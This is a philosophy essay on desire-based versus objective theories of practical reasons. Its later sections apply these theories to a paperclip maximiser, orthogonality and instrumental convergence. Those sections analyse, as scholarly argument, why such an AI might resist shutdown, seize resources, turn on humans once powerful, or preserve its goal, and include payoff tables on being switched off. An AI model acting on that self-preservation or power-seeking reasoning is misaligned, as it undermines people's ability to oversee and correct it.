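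Manne defends this by distinguishing two uses of "ought". An evaluative "ought" describes how people or things should be, while a prescriptive "ought" is used to tell someone what to do. She thinks only the prescriptive kind implies a reason. In the evaluative sense, the husband ought to care about his wife, and his not caring is a serious defect. If he cared, he would have a reason to stop hurting her, but Manne argues that it does not follow that he has this reason while he does not care.

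She compares this with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man ought to go to help his neighbours, and if he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, because they would wait for him in vain. He doesn't go. It would be a mistake to conclude that he ought to tell them just because he would have to if he behaved as he should.

The comparison shows that we cannot infer that the husband has a reason from the fact that he ought to care. Manne argues that he lacks one by connecting reasons with advice. Advice is appropriate only if the person can follow it, and she thinks following moral advice as such requires some capacity to care about what it concerns. Telling this man to respect his wife would be a bit like telling a stone not to fall on her head. Other people can still threaten him, lock him up or send him for treatment, and they may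 be obliged to help his wife escape. They act on their own reasons, so they needn't assume he shares them.

Manne is not a Humean in the sense used here, because she thinks that objective values provide reasons and that a lack of desire only vetoes them. A Humean can borrow her distinction between the two uses of "ought" without accepting the rest of her theory.

The connection with advice is more doubtful. In a later version, which Brunero discusses, Manne holds that a consideration is a reason for someone only if an ideal adviser could get her to recognise it by reasoning with her. Brunero replies that people also reason about others who are not present to be persuaded. Two friends might list the pros and cons of a third friend's going to a particular university without asking which points would sway him. The wife's suffering seems to belong on such a list for her husband, even if mentioning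 it to him would be pointless. Schroeder's example of Nate raises a similar problem. Nate seems to have a reason to go home, because a surprise party is waiting for him there, but no adviser could mention this reason without spoiling the surprise.

Emphasising the husband's incapacity also makes it harder to blame him, because incapacity is often an excuse. Manne allows that we can blame him to the extent that he is responsible for becoming so callous. This works if he once cared enough to have a reason to avoid becoming callous, but it wouldn't work for someone like Liz if she had never cared about anyone.

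### What blame requires

A Humean can therefore condemn Liz, stop her and punish her without saying that she had a reason to refrain. Parfit's supporters will answer that this falls short of blame, and whether they are right depends on what blame is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson holds that one kind of blame is judging that a person has fallen short of some standard of excellence and that the act reflects what she stands for. Someone can make this judgement dispassionately. Liz's cruelty clearly falls short of such a standard and reflects what she values, so she is to blame in this sense whether or not she had a reason to refrain. If blame is nothing more than this judgement, the second step of the argument is false.

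But people often address their blame to the wrongdoer and expect an answer. De Mesel illustrates the difference between addressed and non-addressed blame with a scene from E. M. Forster's novel *Howards End* in which Margaret Schlegel blames her husband. Addressed blame seems to demand that the wrongdoer recognise that she should have acted differently. If Liz had no reason to act differently, it is hard to see what we could demand that she recognise.

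Williams accepted that blame involves something fictional. In a remark Manne quotes, he says that this fiction can help recruit people into a "deliberative community". Blaming someone may treat him as if he already shared our reasons, and if he wants our respect, it may lead him to share them. This could explain why it is useful to blame people who had no reason to act otherwise, but it would not make the blame accurate. Blame is also no use with Liz, who does not care about anyone's approval.

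If all blame is of the kind Watson describes, a Humean can keep Foot's view that Liz acts wrongly even though she had no reason to refrain. But if being to blame for wrongdoing means being open to a justified demand addressed to the wrongdoer, and such a demand requires a reason, a Humean who accepts claim 4 has to say that Liz is not to blame. The Humean must then either allow that people can do wrong without an excuse and still not be to blame, or agree with Harman or Mackie that torture is not wrong for Liz.

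A good test of these theories is the case of a wrongdoer who understands exactly what morality requires and could comply, but has no desire that complying would serve. If blame addressed to him is still justified, such blame doesn't require a reason that depends on the wrongdoer's desires. A Humean would conclude that it doesn't require the wrongdoer to have had any reason to comply, while an objectivist would conclude that he had a reason whatever he desired. Asking whether people stop blaming a wrongdoer once they learn that he cannot understand morality is a weaker test. They may be excusing his incapacity, which tells us little about whether blame requires a reason.

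## How far intuitions about reasons count as evidence

Both objections to desire-based theories rest on judgements about imaginary people such as Liz and Lucille. But Humeans rely on such judgements too, since their case begins with Ronnie and Bradley. If these judgements are poor evidence, both the objections and the case for the Humean theory are much weaker.

### Starting from reasons that people do not share

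Schroeder starts with Ronnie because he thinks we should study a kind of thing by comparing it with things that are not of that kind. We can compare Japheth's descendants with people who are not descended from him, but we cannot do this with Eve, because everyone is descended from her. We can still use Eve to test an account. If studying Japheth suggests that an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of a parent, and so on, the account is wrong unless Eve stands in that relation to everyone. Schroeder likewise uses moral reasons, such as the one Katie's need for help provides, to test a theory of reasons rather than to find one, and he counts it as a serious mark against a theory if it cannot explain them. A Humean who follows his method therefore cannot ignore the judgement that Liz has a reason.

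The rule does not by itself favour desires, since Al's promise to Rose and Larry's being Anne's father also give them reasons that other people lack. Schroeder traces these reasons to universal ones, and also asks whether either case could be a model for the reason to help Katie. Al has his reason because he made a promise, and most people have promised Katie nothing. Larry's case could be a model only if everyone were Katie's father. Everyone is Katie's fellow human being, but Larry's special reason to look after Anne comes from being Anne's father. Ronnie's case is a better model if people's varied desires can explain why they all have a reason to help Katie. The too-few-reasons objection denies that they can, so the argument depends on hypotheticalism's disputed account of universal reasons.

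Schroeder's most ambitious argument compares reasons with triangles. A closed figure with three straight sides is a triangle because that is what it is to be a triangle, and no further shape is needed to explain why. If Ronnie's desire explains his reason in this way, such a desire is part of what it is to have a reason, so every reason must involve one. The argument assumes that the only other explanation would be a universal reason to do what one wants, an assumption Schroeder calls a conjecture.

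Where one starts also affects what seems to need explaining. As Schroeder describes the history, rationalists such as Ralph Cudworth and Richard Price thought that universal reasons need no explanation, and that the puzzle is why some people have reasons that others lack. On the opposite view, each person has her own reasons, and the puzzle is why they overlap so much. Someone who starts with either Ronnie's reason or the reason to help Katie will therefore want an explanation of the other.

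### McPherson's reply

McPherson accepts the rule for the sake of argument but denies that it favours the dancing case of Ronnie and Bradley. We can also compare desires that seem to give reasons with desires that don't, such as the desire of the man in Williams's example to drink petrol that he mistakes for gin. Schroeder's theory takes no account of this comparison, because it allows uninformed desires to give reasons. McPherson therefore thinks it is ad hoc to start with Ronnie and Bradley.

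McPherson also argues that the dancing case conflicts with the theory it is meant to support. Schroeder thinks an act can promote a desire very weakly. If Bradley is like most people, he has some aim that going to the party would serve because of the dancing. For example, the dancing might draw a crowd, and someone in it might offer him a job. The dancing would then be a reason for Bradley to go, and the contrast with Ronnie would disappear. McPherson objects that one cannot support a theory with a claim that would be false if the theory were true.

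Schroeder distrusts judgements that someone has no reason to do something, because he thinks people mistake very weak reasons for no reasons. But the judgement that Bradley has no reason to go is also of this kind. McPherson points out that Schroeder can't dismiss all such judgements, because Schroeder's method depends on knowing who lacks a reason.

One could repair the argument by comparing the strength of the two men's reasons. Even if Bradley has a weak reason to go, the dancing gives Ronnie a much stronger one, and the difference still seems to come from their psychology. But this suggests that stronger desires give stronger reasons, so the repaired argument suits a proportionalist better than Schroeder.

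### Street's evolutionary argument

Street's argument against objectivists concerns where people's judgements about reasons come from. Suppose that early humans who saw a child's hunger as a reason to feed it left more descendants than those who did not. Their descendants would tend to see it as a reason too. Evolution would have favoured this judgement because of what it led parents to do, whether or not it matched any truth independent of what people value. Objectivists therefore seem to have to say that natural causes led people to roughly the right judgements by luck. Street thinks it is irresponsible to keep trusting judgements that could be right only by luck.

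Street compares the objectivist to someone who enters the New York Lottery and insists, before hearing the result, that they have won. Countless systems of values are coherent, including those of Caligula and of people who devote themselves to counting blades of grass. If only a few of these systems match the independent truth, Street argues, ours is probably not among them. Constructivists avoid this problem because they think people's reasons depend on the values they actually have, wherever those values came from.

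Chappell accepts that objectivists must consider themselves lucky, but he rejects the comparison with a lottery. Someone who knows how a lottery works should give every ticket the same chance. No draw decided which values are correct, so we need not give every coherent system of values the same credence, or degree of confidence. Even if there were a million systems, someone could give 99 per cent of her credence to those on which pain is bad, rather than one in a million to each. Chappell thinks pain is overwhelmingly more likely to be bad in itself than good in itself.

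He also distinguishes two kinds of luck. If someone's way of forming beliefs is unreliable, she can be right only by luck, and learning this should make her less confident. But a person can also be lucky to have acquired a reliable way of forming beliefs, perhaps because she narrowly escaped growing up in a cult. She has no reason to doubt her beliefs just because she could easily have ended up with worse ones.

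This reply relies on the judgements that Street questions, since Chappell assumes that pain is bad when he assigns his credences. Parfit thinks that objectivists cannot avoid relying on such judgements. He imagines a despot who demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about what time it is. Nobody could meet the demand, but that would not show that the clock was wrong.

The reply shows that objectivists can consistently keep trusting their judgements. It does not explain how people came to have reliable judgements, and Chappell admits that objectivists need to say more about this. A coherent sadist could also defend his values by giving them a high credence from the start. So people who are already convinced that Liz has a reason can remain convinced, but they have no new argument to offer a Humean.

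### Whether subjectivists can trust their own examples

Evolution presumably shaped subjectivists' judgements too, but this is less of a problem for a Humean's judgements about particular reasons. On Schroeder's account, someone who desires a thing tends to be struck by considerations that would help him get it, and to see them as reasons. Ronnie's desire to dance both leads him to see the dancing as a reason and helps make it one, so it is no accident that he is right.

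McPherson objects that this explains only how people know their own reasons. Ronnie's desires do not make a stranger see anything as a reason for Ronnie. Yet when people hear that Katie needs help, they seem to judge that someone else has a reason to help her as directly as they judge that they do. Schroeder admits that his account treats the two judgements differently and says this has bothered him for some time. He suggests that people may judge someone else's reasons by imagining being in that person's place, or by applying general beliefs.

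If philosophers judge Liz's and Ronnie's reasons by imagining being them, they may be more reliable about Ronnie. Most people know what it is like to want to go to a party and what it is like not to, but very few know what it is like to care about nobody. Someone who imagines being Liz may keep their own concern for the child, and so find it obvious that Liz has a reason. Humeans could use this to explain why the judgement about Liz might be mistaken. It does not show that the judgement is mistaken, since objectivists think the reason comes from the child's pain and not from anything in Liz's mind.

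Subjectivism is also a general claim about what all reasons depend on, and most subjectivists think it is true even for people who don't want it to be. If evolution could have led people to believe falsely that children's needs matter whatever anyone wants, it could also have led them to believe falsely that their own desires matter. Subjectivists therefore can't use evolution to dismiss Katie's case as evidence about the nature of reasons while relying on Ronnie's.

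### Judges from other cultures and other planets

Philosophers often assume that ordinary people believe in objective moral truths. Earlier experiments seemed to confirm this, because most participants thought that when two people disagree about a moral question, one of them must be wrong. In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that participants had been imagining two people from the same culture, much as an American might insist that January is a winter month until she thinks of Australia.

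In their first experiment, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive, and Dylan tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. In each case, one of the participant's classmates thinks the act is wrong and a second judge thinks it is permissible. The second judge was one of the following:

- Sam, an ordinary student at the same college
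- a member of the Mamilons, an isolated Amazonian tribe with a warrior culture
- a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love, whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. The researchers found a similar but weaker pattern among 151 students in Singapore. The pattern also appeared when 61 students in Charleston considered all three judges, so participants gave different answers even when they could compare the cases.

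Participants were less relativist about factual questions than about moral ones. Among 88 students at Duke University, average agreement that either the classmate or the Mamilon must be wrong was 3.3 for moral questions and 5.5 for factual ones, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter.

The main result has held up well. Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the reproducibility of experimental philosophy*, had 20 teams repeat 40 studies, and about 70 per cent of the results replicated. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the original study among the successes. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, found the same pattern among 615 American adults.

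| Average agreement that at least one judge must be wrong | Same culture | Other culture | Alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, New York | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, Charleston | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Sousa and colleagues, online | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

Sousa and colleagues doubt that these answers show relativism. They suspected that participants thought the alien had misunderstood the act, perhaps because it did not realise that the passer-by objected to being stabbed. When asked, participants were less confident that the alien understood this, and those who doubted it tended to give more relativist answers. But this did not explain the whole effect, because average agreement was still about 1.1 points lower for the alien than for the fellow American after the researchers took these assumptions into account.

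A further experiment with 238 adults varied whether the alien felt pain and whether it understood that humans dislike being stabbed. Participants could say that only the human who condemned the stabbing was correct, that both the human and the alien were correct, or that there was no truth of the matter. When the alien neither felt pain nor understood this, 48 per cent said that only the human was correct. The figure was 70 per cent when the alien understood but felt no pain, and only slightly higher, at 74 per cent, when it both understood and felt pain.

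This matters for Liz and Caligula, who know exactly what torture does to its victims. The original experiment might suggest that people become relativists when they imagine such alien minds, but the later one suggests that most people would still think Caligula was wrong to approve of torture.

The answers may also depend partly on how people want to appear. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (2024) reports that participants' answers about whether morality is objective changed when they tried to impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. Simply telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect.

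Participants in these experiments were never asked whether the alien had a reason to refrain from stabbing anyone. The alien only judged what a human had done, and participants said whether its judgement could be correct. Foot could accept that the alien's judgement was mistaken and still deny that the alien had any reason to refrain. In one of the original experiments, participants were asked whether both judges had good reasons, but these were reasons for their beliefs, not for action.

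### What philosophers believe

Surveys of philosophers do not settle the matter either. In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the PhilPapers Survey. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral truths, and 26 per cent favoured anti-realism. But these figures do not show how many reject desire-based theories, because a moral realist can also think, as Schroeder does, that desires explain universal moral reasons.

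When 1,024 philosophers answered a more detailed question, 27 per cent favoured non-naturalism, which is closest to Parfit's view, and 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, on which moral facts are part of the natural world. Another 21 per cent favoured constructivism and 5 per cent error theory.

The survey also asked about practical reason, and PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the options as "Kantian, Humean, or Aristotelian". These labels do not clearly separate people who think all reasons depend on desires from people who don't. Someone could choose "Humean" because she accepts Hume's theory of motivation, and still think that everyone has a reason to help Katie.

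Philosophers also disagree about method. When asked which methods were most useful or important, 49 per cent favoured intuition-based philosophy and 29 per cent rejected or leaned against it.

### Evidence that could change minds

A more useful experiment would describe someone who understands what torture does but has no desire that would be served by refraining from it. Participants would say separately whether torture is wrong for her, whether she is to blame and whether she has any reason to refrain, however weak. If most people said that it was wrong but that she had no reason to refrain, objectivists could no longer claim that ordinary judgement supports universal reasons. If most people said that she did have a reason, Humeans would find it harder to claim that people confuse having a reason with acting wrongly or being to blame.

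Other evidence could test Schroeder's account of how people know about reasons. He says he might change it if research on child development showed that people form judgements about their own and other people's reasons in the same way.

Experiments like these can show what people think, but people might be wrong about reasons. An objectivist would have a stronger reply to Street if she could explain how humans came to recognise reasons that do not depend on their values. A Humean could weaken the objectivist's case by showing that Liz's own desires give her a strong reason not to torture, without implying that everyone has reasons to do everything. The judgement that Liz has this reason would then no longer favour objectivism, because both theories could explain it.

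## What each theory says of an artificial agent with one goal

Liz and Caligula are human, so it is hard to imagine them without any of the usual human attachments. An artificial agent could lack them from the start. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If it became powerful enough, it might turn the whole world into paperclips, including people, whom it could use as material without hating them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the example to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

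Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that high intelligence does not rule out a goal like this. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind might not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither of these exceptions applies to an intelligent machine that wants paperclips.

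### Existence, motivation and reasons

Three questions about the maximiser are easy to confuse: whether it could exist, whether moral considerations would motivate it, and whether it has moral reasons.

According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a paperclip maximiser could exist. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But the too-few-reasons objection concerns every possible agent, so the example matters as long as such a machine is possible, even if nobody ever builds one.

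Bostrom notes that his thesis gets support from Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but does not depend on it. Even if believing an act to be right could move an agent without any desire, a strong enough desire for paperclips might override that belief, or the agent might be extremely intelligent and still never form it.

Neither answer settles whether the maximiser has moral reasons, and Bostrom leaves this open. He takes no stand on whether Parfit's man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays is irrational, and says only that such a man could be an excellent planner. Similarly, there could be objective moral facts that a brilliant planner was unable to grasp. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, adds that an agent can recognise an obligation without being compelled to fulfil it. So even if the maximiser would certainly ignore a person in need, it might still have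 a reason to help, and theories of reasons disagree about whether it does.

### A stranger in the factory

Suppose a stranger is trapped under a fallen shelf in the maximiser's factory. Lifting the shelf would take the maximiser a few seconds, in which it could otherwise make five paperclips.

On Schroeder's hypotheticalism, the stranger's need is a reason for the maximiser to help only if it helps explain why helping would promote what the maximiser wants. Schroeder's official definition of promotion concerns the probability of satisfying a desire, and a desire for as many paperclips as possible is never simply satisfied. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the maximiser wants there to be a trillion paperclips, and that its options give it the following chances:

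| Act | Chance of a trillion paperclips |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% |
| Help the stranger | 50.0001% |
| Harm the stranger | 50.0001% |
| Carry on making paperclips | 50.01% |

Helping the stranger is slightly better than doing nothing, even with the loss of five paperclips, because he might one day repair a machine. Harming him is also better than doing nothing, by the same amount, because he might one day switch a machine off. The fact that he is trapped helps explain both results, because it means he would be grateful for help and cannot run away. The definition therefore gives the maximiser a reason to help him and a reason to harm him, as one would expect from McPherson's explosion objection.

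Whether the maximiser ought to help then depends on how strong these reasons are. According to proportionalism, the reasons to help and to harm are equally strong, and the reason to keep making paperclips is a hundred times as strong as either, so the maximiser ought to leave the stranger where he is.

On Schroeder's account, a consideration's weight depends on how much weight all deliberators have reason to place on it. If the maximiser is a deliberator, it must share those reasons, so placing more weight on helping than on harming must promote paperclip production. Doing so may have a tiny chance of promoting it, but so may placing more weight on harming. We must then make the same comparison between reasons for placing weight, and nothing in the maximiser's desire favours the stranger.

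### Losing the only desire

Schroeder hoped to show that people would keep their moral reasons even if they lost any one of their desires. McPherson points out that this requires at least two of an agent's desires to support each moral reason. The maximiser has only one final desire, so if it stopped wanting paperclips, it would lose every reason it has, including any reason to help the stranger.

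The maximiser's instrumental desires can preserve its reason to help the stranger when other instrumental desires disappear, but not when its final desire does. The maximiser wants wire, electricity and working machines as well as paperclips, and helping the stranger might promote several of these desires. If it lost its desire for electricity, it could still have the reason because of its desire for wire. But it wants all these things only for the sake of paperclips. If it no longer wanted paperclips, it would have no use for wire, and if it went on wanting wire anyway, it would have acquired a new final desire.

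Schroeder, who accepts that he is in "broadly the same boat" as Velleman, could borrow Velleman's reply and say that a machine without its only desire would no longer be an agent. But the maximiser's reason would still depend on one particular desire, which is what Schroeder hoped to avoid.

Schroeder could also restrict the claim that everyone has moral reasons. The claim does not cover the maximiser if "everyone" means all possible human beings, but it might if "everyone" means all moral agents. Unlike the young children and animals that Schroeder leaves out, the maximiser might be able to write an excellent essay on ethics. To exclude it, he would have to say that appreciating a moral reason involves caring about something other than paperclips, such as other people's expectations. His theory would then avoid a counterexample, but the stranger's need would have no more force for the maximiser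 than before.

### Better desires, better agents and other ends

Idealising the maximiser's desires does not help the stranger much. A single desire cannot conflict with others, and a desire for as many paperclips as possible is already perfectly general. If the maximiser vividly imagines the stranger's pain, it feels nothing and is disposed to do nothing, so Smith's test of imagination reveals no mismatch. In a passage that Clark quotes, Velleman accepts Williams's premise that a reason must be able to engage a motive that the agent has or could reach by sound deliberation. It is hard to see how sound deliberation could lead from a desire for paperclips to concern for the stranger.

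Better information could remove even the slight reason the maximiser has under hypotheticalism. A fully informed adviser might know that the stranger will never touch a machine again. Helping him would then certainly mean five fewer paperclips, so the adviser would tell the maximiser to ignore him.

Smith's later argument from agency implies instead that the maximiser has a reason to free the stranger if it can understand criticism for failing to act on a reason, because its ideal counterpart would care about everyone's agency. But the argument relies on the claim that a Humean agent's success is fragile, and a maximiser that protected its goal and could overpower everyone would have little to fear. Smith can answer that he is comparing how reliably ideal agents succeed across all the circumstances they might face, including ones in which they are weak. The maximiser could accept this and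 still ask why its reasons should depend on a comparison that matters so little to its own success.

For Street, the maximiser has reasons only if it values something. If it is merely disposed to produce paperclips, as the radio man is disposed to turn on radios, it has no reasons at all, even to make paperclips. If it sees things as counting in favour of making paperclips, it has reason to make them, and it would be making a mistake to stop and help the stranger for his own sake. Unlike Caligula, it does not value anyone's suffering, but Street would have to say that it had reason to harm the stranger if that were the best way to make more paperclips.

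On Finlay's semantics, the stranger's need is a reason to help relative to the end of keeping him safe, and the five lost paperclips are a reason not to help relative to the end of making paperclips. Both statements are true, but only the second reason matters to the maximiser, because only that reason is connected to something that motivates it.

Objectivists have the simplest answer. For Parfit, the stranger's need gives the maximiser a strong reason to help, and it has almost no reason not to, since five more paperclips are worth very little and wanting them provides no reason. On a mixed view, the maximiser's desire gives it some reason to keep making paperclips, so a defender has to explain why even an overwhelming desire for them does not outweigh a person's life. She could say that the object of a desire limits how strong a reason the desire can provide. It is uncertain whether most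 people would agree that such a machine has a reason to help, since the experiments with a pentagon-loving alien tested people's views about its moral judgements, not its reasons.

| Theory | Does the maximiser have a reason to help the stranger? | Would it have a reason to harm him if this produced more paperclips? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheticalism about all agents | Yes, if helping has even a slight advantage over doing nothing, but its weight is unclear | Yes, but its weight is unclear |
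| Hypotheticalism with moral reasons only for humans or moral agents | The theory no longer promises one | Yes |
| Proportionalism | Only as strong as the expected gain in paperclips | Yes, as strong as the expected gain |
| Idealised desires | Only if its improved desires favour helping, which seems unlikely unless helping produces paperclips | Yes, unless its improved desires oppose it |
| Smith's argument from agency | Yes, but its weight is vague | Perhaps, but it would also have a reason not to interfere with him |
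| Street's constructivism | Only if its values support helping | Yes, if it values paperclips |
| Finlay's semantics | Yes, relative to the stranger's safety, but the reason is not important for the maximiser | Yes, relative to making paperclips |
| Parfit's objectivism | Yes, whatever it wants | No, because more paperclips are not worth having |

### Survival and resources

The maximiser probably does share some reasons with most other agents. Bostrom observes that agents with very different final goals often need the same means, which he calls instrumental convergence. Most goals are easier to achieve if the agent survives, keeps its present goals, reasons well, and has good technology and plenty of resources. Even if the maximiser does not fear destruction, it has a reason to avoid it, because it can usually make more paperclips if it survives.

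Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* connects this idea with Schroeder's attempt to explain universal moral reasons, because both depend on acts that serve almost any goal. Sharadin finds similar reasoning in Kant, who on a common interpretation argues that everyone sometimes needs help to achieve their ends and so has a reason to want a world in which people help one another. Kant and Schroeder use such reasoning to support morality, but Bostrom uses it to explain why artificial agents might be dangerous. An agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi may cooperate with people for years. If it then expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity, it has an instrumental reason to do that instead.

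Sharadin doubts that agents with almost any goal have dangerous reasons of this kind. He argues that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Acquiring vast resources rather than none would serve nearly any goal, but acquiring vast resources rather than moderate ones would serve only some. Someone who wants a stick of gum is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. On this view, helping the stranger in the factory rather than doing nothing promotes the maximiser's goal, but helping him rather than harming him does not, because both give the same chance of success.

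This is a good reason to doubt that every artificial agent would seek unlimited resources, but it does not apply to an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, since it could always use more steel to make more. Bostrom argues that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources if it gave up nothing by doing so, because it could use them to recheck its count repeatedly.

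Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power is useful for most goals, it does not follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Competing values like these often stop people from acting on a convergent reason. The maximiser, by definition, has none. Thorstad's objection therefore gives us reason to doubt that real artificial agents would behave like the maximiser, but it does not give the maximiser itself a reason to hold back.

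### Cooperation and power

A Humean might hope that cooperation provides something closer to a moral reason, since it often requires treating others well. Suppose that the maximiser works with people who might switch it off if it refuses to help them. If it helps, it makes 900 paperclips a day. If it refuses, it makes 1,000 a day unless they switch it off, in which case it makes none. If *q* is the probability that they switch it off when it refuses, refusing produces an average of 1,000 × (1 − *q*) paperclips a day.

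| Chance of being switched off (*q*) | Paperclips if it helps | Average if it refuses | Advantage of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| 20% | 900 | 800 | 100 |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | −90 |

As the maximiser becomes more powerful and harder to switch off, the advantage of helping shrinks. If the chance of being switched off falls below 10 per cent, it does better by refusing. Power may also increase what it can gain by refusing. If it could seize the people's steel and make 1,500 paperclips a day, helping would be better only if the chance of being switched off were above 40 per cent.

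This kind of reason depends on what other people can do to the maximiser, not on what they need. The trapped stranger cannot switch anything off, so unless he has friends who can, the maximiser has little to gain by bargaining with him. People in the greatest need often have the least power, so they would often have the weakest claim to its help.

The maximiser could still have a reason to help people after it becomes powerful if it changed its own final goal. People who expect it to turn on them once it is strong have grounds to switch it off now, and they will not believe its promises. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in this position might make such a change. In their story, a paperclip maximiser rewrites itself to care about its programmers'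 desires as much as about paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips if people let it survive. It later makes its code easier to inspect so that people can see that the change is real. After the change, it really wants people to get what they want, so on a desire-based theory it has a reason to help them that does not disappear when it becomes powerful.

By then, however, it no longer has only one goal. Miller and his co-authors also expect such changes only when other agents are strong enough to matter. A maximiser that quickly became far more powerful than everyone else would not need to make itself trustworthy.

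Sekatskaya thinks that artificial agents might adopt cooperative norms that resemble human morality if cooperation remained mutually beneficial, and asks why a powerful system would not later delete those norms. She imagines a pill that would make people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even for a reward, and an artificial agent that identified with its moral values might refuse to delete them for the same reason. This could explain why the rewritten machine would keep its new concern for people, but it gives the original maximiser no reason to acquire that concern, since the maximiser has no such concern to protect.

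### Whether a clever agent would question its goal

The maximiser might also come to care about people by thinking about its goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for fearing superintelligent AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that such an AI would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up, so Müller and Cannon think a machine with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same.

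Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that the maximiser could reflect on its goal but doubts that it would change that goal. Suppose it considers adopting the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will usually keep the one it has.

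Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will create and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips, not because it had discovered that ecosystems matter more.

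Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a superintelligent machine built to win at the board game Go could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but not that keeping promises is better than breaking them. Häggström replies that the machine could consider the claim about promises and reject it as false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", keeping promises is no better in itself. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to accept the claim about promises, just as it would be less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

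This reply assumes that "better" refers to the machine's own goal, and an objectivist would reject that assumption. Häggström says that morality would be sure to change the machine's behaviour only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them had to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, but admits that if they did, his defence of stable goals would be partly circular.

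An objectivist about reasons does not need all three claims. Parfit could hold that the stranger's need gives the maximiser a reason to help even if it never recognises this reason, or recognises it and does nothing. So Häggström's claim that the maximiser would keep its goal, if true, counts against predictions that it would become moral, but not against the view that it has moral reasons.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Once the maximiser has stopped wanting paperclips, it can hardly be failing to take the means to something it wants. Häggström could respond that, while the maximiser still wants paperclips, it has a reason not to press a button that would remove this desire, since pressing it would lead to fewer paperclips. But even if rationality permits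 the maximiser to drop its goal, it does not follow that it would care about the stranger instead.

The outcome of such reflection matters more to theories that count only improved desires. Häggström, crediting a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent's goals as following a path while it reflects on them. If the orthogonality thesis is right, these paths could end at almost any goal, but if his three claims about morality are right, they all end at the same one. There may also be intermediate possibilities. Smith's 1994 theory required every path to end at the same goal. If many end points are possible and the maximiser's path ends at paperclips, then on a theory that counts only improved desires, it has a reason to lift the shelf only if doing so would produce more paperclips.

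## Whether existing AI systems have desires that could ground reasons

The paperclip maximiser wants paperclips by stipulation, but what an existing AI system wants, if anything, is a factual question. On a desire-based theory, a machine that wants nothing has no reasons. The most plausible candidates for having desires are language-model agents. A language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a text will continue, and further training turns it into an assistant. It becomes an agent when people connect it to tools so that it can carry out tasks over many steps. If such an agent is given the task of repairing a program that fails its automatic tests, whether it wants to repair the program depends on what a desire is.

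### Three tests for desire

If a desire is a disposition to act so as to bring something about, we could test for one by putting obstacles in the agent's way. An agent that wants to fix a program, for example, should try another repair if the first fails, and look for the faulty file if someone moves it. Smith thinks that even great white sharks have desires in this sense, and many language-model agents probably would too. But he also treats a disposition to be pleased as part of a final desire, and it is much less clear that a language model is ever pleased.

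Passing the test would not show that the agent wants to repair the program for its own sake. If it stops as soon as the user cancels the task, its desire was probably instrumental, and its final desire, if it has one, may be to do what users ask.

If a desire instead directs attention to considerations that would help satisfy it, as Schroeder thinks, we would look at what the agent picks out from a long error log. We would also look at its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, though this is imperfect evidence because the considerations it writes down may not be the ones that affect its choice. Most language models also contain a calculation that engineers call "attention", but it runs whatever the text is about, so it does not show that the model has a desire in Schroeder's sense.

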